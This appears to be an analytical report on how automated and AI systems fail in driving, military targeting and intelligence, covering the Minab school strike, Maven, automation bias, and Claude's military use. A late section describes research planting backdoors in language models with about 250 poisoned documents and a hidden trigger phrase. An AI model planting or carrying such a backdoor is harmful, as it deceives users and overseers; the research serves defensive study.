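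The software must also detect when it is in a situation it cannot handle, so that it can break off at the right moment. Jensen and colleagues warn that modern systems can be "confidently wrong", as the Air Force's missile recogniser was. They describe DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, which aims to build learning systems that can assess their own competence. An army can meanwhile restrict drones to the weather and terrain in which it has tested them, although an enemy who learns of the restriction may attack in other conditions, such as snow.

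### What compulsory reporting adds

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency about the Santa Monica collision the same day and filed its compulsory report five days later. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* used such reports to examine 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that had caused an injury or set off an airbag. In one, an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. By this account, nothing touched the Waymo, so Waymo's crash-rate comparison would leave the crash out.

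Companies need not disclose how far their cars drive, which leaves a large gap in the reports. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, but could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage. This method covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show how often each company's cars crash.

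The reports also take a lot of work to use. IIHS removed hundreds of duplicates, then used the descriptions of 736 crashes to judge which were serious enough to count, and kept 22%. Its paper, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as the number of cars grows.

The school-bus fault had caused no crashes, so crash reports could not have revealed it. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations, and NHTSA (2025) opened its investigation after a media report. Under the recall system, Waymo then had to provide information that crash reports lack. It had to describe the fault, name the affected software releases and say when it found and fixed the problem. Because Waymo had stated when the fix was complete, NHTSA could count later incidents and question whether the fix had worked.

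Armed forces investigate their own accidents but often do not publish the findings, so other armies and outside engineers cannot learn from them. Even a secret register would help a force that uses attack drones, if each unit recorded the software version, the weather, the intended target and whatever it could learn about the result. The register would also need to include every launch, successful or not, so that the force could calculate its failure rate.

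## The missile strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a city of about 80,000 people in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. US intelligence records still described the site as a military facility. That description passed through the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting platform, and nobody corrected it before the launch.

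The documented failures are an outdated record and a belief among some staff that software would catch such mistakes. No public evidence shows that a model examined the school and misclassified it. A system can therefore contribute to a disaster without making a wrong prediction, if people check less because they rely on it to find errors.

The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, written by Bloomberg reporters and published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and said they could share only some of what they knew.

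Counts of the dead vary. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 156: 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The school had 403 pupils.

### A record that nobody corrected

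The school stood on land that was once inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. It was less than 100 yards from an IRGC naval installation. According to Amnesty International, the wall between them was built between 2013 and 2016, and commercial satellite images suggest that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

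In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the database the US military uses to develop targets, so the remark never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, another Bloomberg report. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years without updating the database. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

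The New York Times also reported that targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated in seven years. Their age does not fully explain the error, because a 2019 image would already have shown the walls and the playground. But someone would have had to look closely at it, and preferably compare it with an older one, to realise that part of the military compound had become something else.

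The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering updates by hand. It holds the national lists of targets and of places that US forces must not strike. The Government Accountability Office said in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. Its planned replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Both systems are now in use, but the authoritative target data still come from MIDB. At least two of the tools that analysts use to record remarks on images have historically had no connection to MIDB.

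The Pentagon knew that target records go out of date. In the mid-2010s, some of its data on places in Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts to update them. In 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, the intelligence services began updating several thousand old records of targets there. That took more than a year, even with new satellite images, so a similar effort for Iran would have had to start long before the attack.

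A stale record resembles a prediction system that nobody retrains after concept drift. The change at Minab was easier to detect than some forms of drift because the site looked different from above and the school operated openly. Reuters found that Iranian business listings included the school.

### From the database to the launch

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The IRGC's navy was a high priority for US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack. The Minab site was still classified as an IRGC facility when staff entered it into Maven along with other possible targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. It is unclear how much of that ranking the software did.

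A target normally passes through the "kill chain", a series of steps involving intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. These checks, like the layers of a malware detector, add little protection if they all fail together. That is likely when every reviewer reads the same database entry and nobody looks for newer evidence. For example, a lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the IRGC's navy has no particular reason to suspect that it is a school.

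A late review could still have brought in new evidence. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes reviewers who recheck targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they usually request a further review with image-recognition software, which can compare old and new satellite images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone requested this at Minab. A weakness of this process is that the software that could detect a change runs only after a person suspects one.

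Commanders can also order "target vetting", in which officials examine new images and any disagreement about what a target is. Military doctrine makes this optional. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable", and Centcom did vet targets before the attack on Iran. If officials vetted the Minab site, they missed changes that had been visible for about eight years.

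No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. The US military had built up a staff of these specialists after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Their work included mapping where civilians were and finding less dangerous ways to attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended their programme in 2025. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had first asked top commanders about the programme, and all of them wanted to keep it.

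The cuts reduced several of these teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Officials involved in the investigation blamed the missing review on these cuts and on a decision to leave the remaining staff out of planning. Such reviews had become routine in recent years, although no rule required them.

Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of noncombatants harmed over the past year, but Bloomberg reported that it is unclear whether a review would have saved the school in Minab. Asking who now lives or works around a target is the check most likely to reveal a school, but it would also have failed if the reviewer had relied on MIDB's list of protected places.

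By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering partly restoring the programme. It had also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026).

### The dispute over AI's role

Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. Why they expected this is unclear.

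Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of tools such as Maven often come to understand the tools differently from how the contract describes them.

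Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said analysts missed or failed to record public information about the school. Albergotti also argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than people can.

That claim is plausible for a simple search of maps and business listings. It is less plausible for image recognition, because the standard model in the satellite test described earlier often misidentified buildings and land use in newer pictures. Detecting a new wall would be easier for software, but someone would still have to find out what the wall meant.

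These accounts are more compatible than they seem. People left the record uncorrected, as Albergotti's sources say. Overreliance on Maven may explain why staff did not catch the mistake later, even if the software did everything Palantir had promised. Published results for Maven's image recognition are poor, but no one has publicly reported that it, or the language model inside the platform, labelled the building.

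It is not known whether staff would have checked more carefully without Maven, or whether anyone had told them that it checked the age of its data. Logs of who opened the entry, which images they saw and for how long would help to establish the first, and training materials could show the second. Bloomberg's sources had more access to such evidence than Albergotti's, who spoke in March, when the investigation had just begun. But Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot compare their statements with the report.

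### The unreleased investigation

By early March, a preliminary review had found that the United States was probably responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, then ordered a full investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted the report in April, and it went to Centcom for review. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited CNN reporting that a review of the intelligence behind the strike had also been delayed.

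In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth wanted to withhold the report until after the US elections. A Pentagon official said that the investigation was ongoing, although others had described it as nearly complete for months. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft had similar language. That deadline would have little effect if the Pentagon kept describing the investigation as unfinished.

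The Pentagon had still not disclosed its conclusions by 27 November, after the elections, according to ABC Color. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although Cooper linked the explosion to a US attack in testimony to Congress in May. President Trump said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

Amnesty International found in March that US forces had broken the law of war by failing to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States and to consider it a war crime. It said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Both findings concern legal duties and do not establish how Maven affected the decision. The public has no account of Maven's role comparable to the timeline that US investigators published after the Uber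 crash in Tempe.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no warning. An analyst who accepts a false "tank" label makes an error of commission. If staff assumed that the Minab record was sound because Maven had not flagged it, that would have been an error of omission.

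People can also trust a system too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. Telling staff to distrust software would therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

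Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each person judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or enemy, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten scenarios with time limits of 10 or 7 seconds.

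In most scenarios, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and whether the advice was correct. The main comparison uses only the easier scenarios, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
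|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516 trials) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592 trials) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch on correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Judging by the trial counts, the 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, and that advice was correct in about half of them. The estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% cover only trials with wrong advice, so they are a better guide to how often people followed wrong advice. They are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of it. Their 95% intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

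In the statistical model, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were 61% lower than the public's, though the 95% interval is wide, from about 19% to 81%. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs almost equally often for both. This suggests that the cadets paid more attention to evidence of reliability.

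The figures for algorithm aversion need more caution. If half of the advice was correct, 44% of all trials is nearly 90% of the trials with correct advice. The measure probably includes people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues say the measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

Several differences between the groups could explain part of the result. The cadets were far better at the task, while the public did little better in the practice rounds than guessing between two answers. Following advice is sensible for someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart. Adjusting for practice scores accounts for some of this, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI. The study also did not test whether military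 training caused the difference.

### Why the cadets' results may not carry over to wartime staff

Cadets in the experiment could easily check the advice. They formed their own opinion before they saw it, and they had a picture that contained the answer. Staff preparing the attack on Iran started with an existing record and would have needed newer images or a source outside the targeting system to find the error. The cadets had short deadlines, but they didn't have to work through hundreds of cases after several long days, and their mistakes killed no one. They could also reject the advice without delaying a commander's plan.

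The experiment measured only errors of commission. Participants never had to notice a problem that the software had failed to flag, and the officials' account of Minab suggests a failure of this kind. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also warn that an organisation can create the same danger through its procedures, for instance by instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Well-trained officers would not necessarily be able to resist such an order.

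A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in a medical informatics journal, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Half of the advice in the cadet experiment was wrong, but a real target list could be much more accurate. If the list is 99.9% correct, a reviewer who checks 100 entries has about a 90% chance of finding no errors, and may conclude that checking is a waste of time.

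The Public Safety Assessment's advice made little difference to how many errors judges made in the randomised trial described earlier, which studied real civilian decisions. The researchers did not deliberately give judges wrong advice, so the trial cannot show how often a judge abandoned a correct view to follow it. The judges also decided individual cases in court, where the defendant could object.

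### Speed and volume

People involved in the Pentagon's review said that before the attack on Iran, Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists, such as assessing how targets fit an operation's aims, from hours to several minutes. That figure does not show how long a person spent checking each target, and no such figure for Minab appears to be public.

An Israeli officer reported a review time of 20 seconds per name for another system, Lavender, but that figure is disputed. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think that the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect, and that the errors commanders accepted reflected Israel's rules of engagement.

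A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but this was the pace of the strikes. Centcom had compiled many of its targets over years. The time available for review depends on the number of reviewers, R, the hours each can work, H, and the number of targets, N:

time per target = R × H / N.

If Centcom's civilian-harm team had spent three eight-hour days checking 1,000 targets, a team of ten would have had about 14 minutes for each target, and one person would have had less than a minute and a half. Fourteen minutes may be long enough to compare old and new satellite pictures and search a map, but a minute and a half probably isn't.

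Faster software can also leave fewer people to notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which about 20 soldiers using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 probably spent their time moving information around, so cutting their jobs does not necessarily make targeting less accurate. But a smaller staff has less time to follow up a doubtful entry.

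Even a low error rate produces many errors when the number of targets is large. If a share e of targets are wrong, the expected number of wrong strikes is N × e. If the errors are also independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ. The rates in this table are invented, because nobody has published the real one:

| Targets | Expected errors at 1% | Chance of at least one | Expected errors at 0.1% | Chance of at least one |
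|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10 | More than 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 50 | More than 99.9% | 5 | 99% |

With an error rate of 0.1%, a planner could truthfully say that 99.9% of the targets were correct and still expect one wrong strike in the first thousand. Nobody can work out the actual rate from Minab alone, because other errors may have gone undetected. Errors also tend to occur together. If the records for a whole province are out of date, the attack may hit several wrong buildings there and none elsewhere.

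When a target list grows and its reviewers have to hurry, wrong strikes increase faster than targets. Suppose that 1% of the entries on a list are wrong and that careful reviewers catch 90% of these. A list of 1,000 targets then leads to one wrong strike on average. If the list doubles and the reviewers, now in a hurry, catch only 70% of the errors, the average rises to six (2,000 × 1% × 30%).

Speed has military value. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a slower attack might have exposed US troops to more missiles. The case for speed is strongest for mobile launchers, which may move within minutes. Planners have much more time to check a building that has stood in the same place for years, at least before the war begins.

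Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti that people may come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut short human review. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses before Congress raised a similar concern in September, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions AI has helped make.

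### Software that checks for stale records

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that review the underlying intelligence again and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts also want software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. In June the Pentagon introduced a similar project that uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps.

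Such a check might well have found the school, but it would also produce false alarms. Suppose, again with invented rates, that ten of 1,000 records are stale, and that the software flags 90% of the stale records and 5% of the accurate ones. It would flag nine stale records and about 50 accurate ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct (its precision). Reviewing about 59 records is far easier than reviewing 1,000, so the check would be useful if staff had time to investigate each flag.

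Software that flags stale records could also encourage people to stop looking for errors it misses. Suppose staff working alone catch half of ten stale records, which leaves five. If they keep checking as carefully as before and the software independently catches 90%, an average of 0.5 remain. If they check only the records the software flags, an average of one remains, which is still better than five. But if the software caught only 30%, relying on it entirely would leave seven, two more than with no software.

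Before the Minab strike, some staff apparently relied on a check that did not exist. The military could detect such misunderstandings before a war by planting errors in practice target lists and recording whether staff, the software or neither found them. It could then repeat the exercise with longer lists and shorter deadlines to measure how much accuracy it loses by going faster.

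## One commercial language model in civilian and military use

A hospital's sepsis alarm and the Navy's equipment forecasts fail in similar ways but share no code, so fixing one does not fix the other. A law firm and an army that use the same language model, however, share a risk because a fault in its parameters or training data affects both. Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, is such a model. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calls it a foundation model, meaning one trained on massive datasets to perform general tasks such as writing text.

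The US government and military used Claude from 2024 until autumn 2026. The government had its own version, ClaudeGov, and no public comparison shows how much it differed from the commercial version. Adapting a finished model usually changes its parameters only slightly, so the two versions probably share many weaknesses.

### Claude in the Maven Smart System

In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, the software that connects the Maven Smart System to language models. CSIS reports that Claude then powered Maven's language functions, which let users ask questions in plain English and analyse documents they upload. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from image recognition, though he was describing the capabilities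 of such models rather than Claude's use in Iran.

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth, the defence secretary, labelled the company a supply-chain risk and gave the Pentagon six months to stop using its products. On 5 October, a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Palantir's technology chief later told CBS that the change had not hindered operations, as Belfiore (2026) reports in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

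The claims about targeting come from anonymous sources. Two people told the Washington Post, as quoted by Reece (2026), that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The BBC's sources said that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran in late September. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, analysts passed data from satellite pictures and drone video to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

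Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disputes the idea that Claude picked targets. It describes Claude as an add-on that helped Maven's other parts work together and made them easier to use, and notes that much of Maven is older than any language model. The Post credits the suggestions to Maven and Claude together, which leaves open the possibility that other software ranked the targets and Claude summarised the result. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* goes further and says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but it probably confuses the targets Maven suggested with the 1,000 that US forces struck.

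Different components need different tests, because a poor image detector may miss a launcher, while a language model may misdescribe one that was detected correctly. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean.

### How predicted text becomes an assessment

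A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates the probability of each possible next token. During training, the loss for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The software generates text by repeatedly picking a likely token and adding it to the text. Further training on examples and ratings turns the model into a system that answers questions.

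Suppose an analyst asks what a ship's cargo is for. The software gives the model the question and any relevant documents, and the model produces a likely continuation. The prediction step doesn't check that continuation against the actual cargo. If the name of an industrial metal often appears near discussions of uranium enrichment, the model may produce a sentence linking the two even when the metal on this ship is for bicycle frames.

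The decision rule in the opening section needs a calibrated probability that the threat is real. A written assessment may use "highly likely" instead, but the model predicts those words the same way it predicts the rest of the text. The probability the model assigns to a phrase also differs from the probability that the phrase is true.

Long reports, like long target lists, have more chances for error. If reports contain 20 independent factual claims, each with a 98% chance of being correct, about one report in three will contain at least one false claim.

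### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the incident that September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), citing four unnamed people. Other news outlets have repeated CNN's account without independently confirming it.

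An analyst at Special Operations Command had put intelligence about the ship's cargo list into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The format probably made the error harder to notice, since commanders are used to trusting such reports.

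Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They traced the claim to the chatbot and called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war", though the latter is a guess about how China would have reacted.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, so nothing links the error to Claude. Which kind it was may matter little, because internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", a former official told CNN (reported in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*). Intelligence experts also said the government has no single standard for verifying these tools' output. More than 1.3 million people had used the Pentagon's own chatbot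 service, GenAI.mil, within five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*.

A New York court dealt with a similar error in Mata v. Avianca, in which a passenger said a serving cart had injured his knee. In 2023 the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim, and his lawyers responded with a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge ordered copies. The passenger's lawyers then filed text that also came from the chatbot. Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and dismissed the claim because the passenger had sued too late.

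Claude has made a smaller error of this kind. In 2025, Anthropic's lawyers admitted that Claude had given the wrong title and authors for a real article while formatting a reference for an expert's statement in a copyright case. Their manual check had missed the mistake.

The airline had a financial interest in disproving the brief, access to the same legal databases as its opponents, and several weeks to check it. The ship's owner could not read or answer a secret intelligence report, so checking it was left to officials inside the military, who did so only after aircraft had taken off.

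### Poisoning with a fixed number of documents

Developers train language models on vast amounts of public text, some of which an attacker can write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much poisoned text an attacker would need. Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, conducted the research jointly.

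The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish. The researchers ran each experiment three times to help rule out luck.

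Using 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, but using 100 did not work reliably. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is about 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and about 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. If success depended on the share of poisoned text, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many documents as the smallest. Diluting the poisoned text in a larger dataset therefore gave no protection.

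Gibberish is easy to notice and does limited harm. The result does not show that 250 documents could make a model misidentify a ship's cargo, and it may not hold for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and later training might weaken the backdoor. There is no public evidence that anyone has poisoned Claude this way.

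A backdoor would be hard to find by ordinary testing, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger phrase. If a commercial model had a backdoor, every customer would receive it, including any army. An enemy could save the backdoor for a war, as it could with weaknesses in malware detectors, and could practise using it on the public version beforehand.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

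A second check can also be useless if it uses the same model as the first. If two checks each miss 5% of errors independently, only 0.25% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 5% get past both.

Most real cases lie in between. Let m be the share of errors that each check misses and ρ the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checks to 1 for identical ones. The share that both miss is

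m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

For m = 0.05 and 10,000 errors:

| Correlation | Share missed by both | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | About 73 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | About 263 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two checks' misses nearly triples the number of errors that get past both. Testing each check separately would not reveal this, because each catches 95% of errors whatever the correlation. Testers have to run both checks on the same errors and count how many both miss.

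When the same model writes and reviews a report, its errors in the two tasks may be highly correlated. The same can happen if an allied army or a contractor checks an assessment with a tool that uses the same model under another name. A human reviewer who reads only the model's summary can also miss what the model missed.

Buying a model from another company protects against shared errors less than it seems to, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong in one test set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some agreement would occur by chance, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. For a similar reason, an attack designed to fool one image-recognition model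 can also fool another.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would never be again. It has since signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Having several suppliers protects the military if one withdraws or fails, but it catches errors only if staff compare the models' answers with one another, and preferably with an outside source such as the cargo list.

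### Does military use weaken safety standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that the rush to adopt AI for defence is lowering safety standards that took decades to establish. They start with the risk threshold, the level above which someone must reduce the risk. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, which gave engineers a number to test designs against.

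Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks and society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West say that no public institution has decided this for AI, so AI companies and safety organisations set their own thresholds. These groups justify lower standards by pointing to an arms race with China, although Starr and his colleagues set strict limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

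Khlaaf and West call AI developers' redefinition of established safety terms "safety revisionism". In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings, but AI developers often use the word for how well a model follows human intentions. They have also redefined terms such as "safety case", traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model can then appear to meet a military standard without anyone having shown that its failure rate is acceptable. Lower standards could spread to civilian life, because military and civilian engineers borrow from each other's safety rules.

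Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a safety threshold for AI because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Under that threshold, a model that misreads 3% of cargo lists would seem safe enough if analysts misread 5%. Correlated failure supports their objection, since a hundred analysts will mostly make different mistakes, while a hundred offices using one model may all make the same mistake on the same day. The objection is weaker for routine drafting, where a person can correct a bad paragraph before it does any harm.

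The Anthropic dispute fits the argument only partly. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote the company as saying that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted a stricter limit than the Pentagon did. The episode still supports the complaint that a contract negotiation, rather than public debate, decided how much risk was acceptable. Khlaaf and West's evidence comes mainly from history and the use of terms, so it does not establish that military AI has caused more accidents than earlier technology.

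### The case for commercial models

Commercial models have many more users than any purely military system, which helps expose their faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 questions, civilians who ask ten million questions a day would trigger it 100 times daily, while a military office that asks 1,000 a day would trigger it about once every three months. If a civilian noticed and reported the error, the developer could repair it before the office encountered it. This advantage disappears for questions that only soldiers ask, such as whether a radar signal belongs to a particular missile.

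Outside researchers and government institutes also test commercial models, while they can test few secret systems. But their tests of commercial models seldom cover military tasks, so an army still needs external validation on its own documents.

A company can repair a fault once and send the new version to all its customers, but the US government treated this ability as a danger. On 25 September 2026, an appeals court in Washington upheld one of the orders against Anthropic, partly because the company trained Claude and could in theory update it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also cited tasks that Claude had refused to perform, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. The Pentagon feared that a refusal by the model during an operation could cause deaths, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope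 Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

An update that fixes one fault can introduce another, as a Waymo software release did with school buses. An army can reduce this risk by testing each version before using it, but testing delays fixes for existing faults. Replacing a model takes even longer. The Pentagon needed more than seven months to stop using Claude. Lauren Kahn, a CSET analyst and former defence official, told the BBC that such models are "not just plug and play".

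### Rules in the European Union and the United States

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, policing and courts, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, guard against poisoning and evasion attacks. The article sets no minimum accuracy, so what counts as "appropriate" depends on the system's purpose and on technical standards.

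These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most such systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents.

Even after Article 15 begins to apply, it will not cover some uses. A tool designed to help judges research the law is high-risk, but a general chatbot that a lawyer uses to write a brief usually is not. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore use Maven without meeting Article 15, while the company that supplies the underlying model would still have duties for the version it sells to civilians in the EU.

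US military policy has no equivalent exclusion, but its strictest AI rules apply to weapons. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including against opponents who adapt, and senior officials must review some of them before development and again before use. A chatbot that drafts an intelligence report is not a weapon, so it can influence an attack without going through that review. Under an older standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers must remove hazards where possible, reduce the rest, and rank each risk by severity and probability. Applying the standard to a language model requires an estimate of how often the model will make a dangerous error, and nobody has published one for Claude in Maven.

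The Pentagon issued a manual on testing AI-enabled systems in December 2024, but has since put more emphasis on speed. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of its independent testing office by about half. His AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of giving the military new commercial models within 30 days of public release and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Thirty days may be enough to repeat standard tests, but it leaves little time to find out how a new model handles cargo lists, target records and other material that its developer has never seen.
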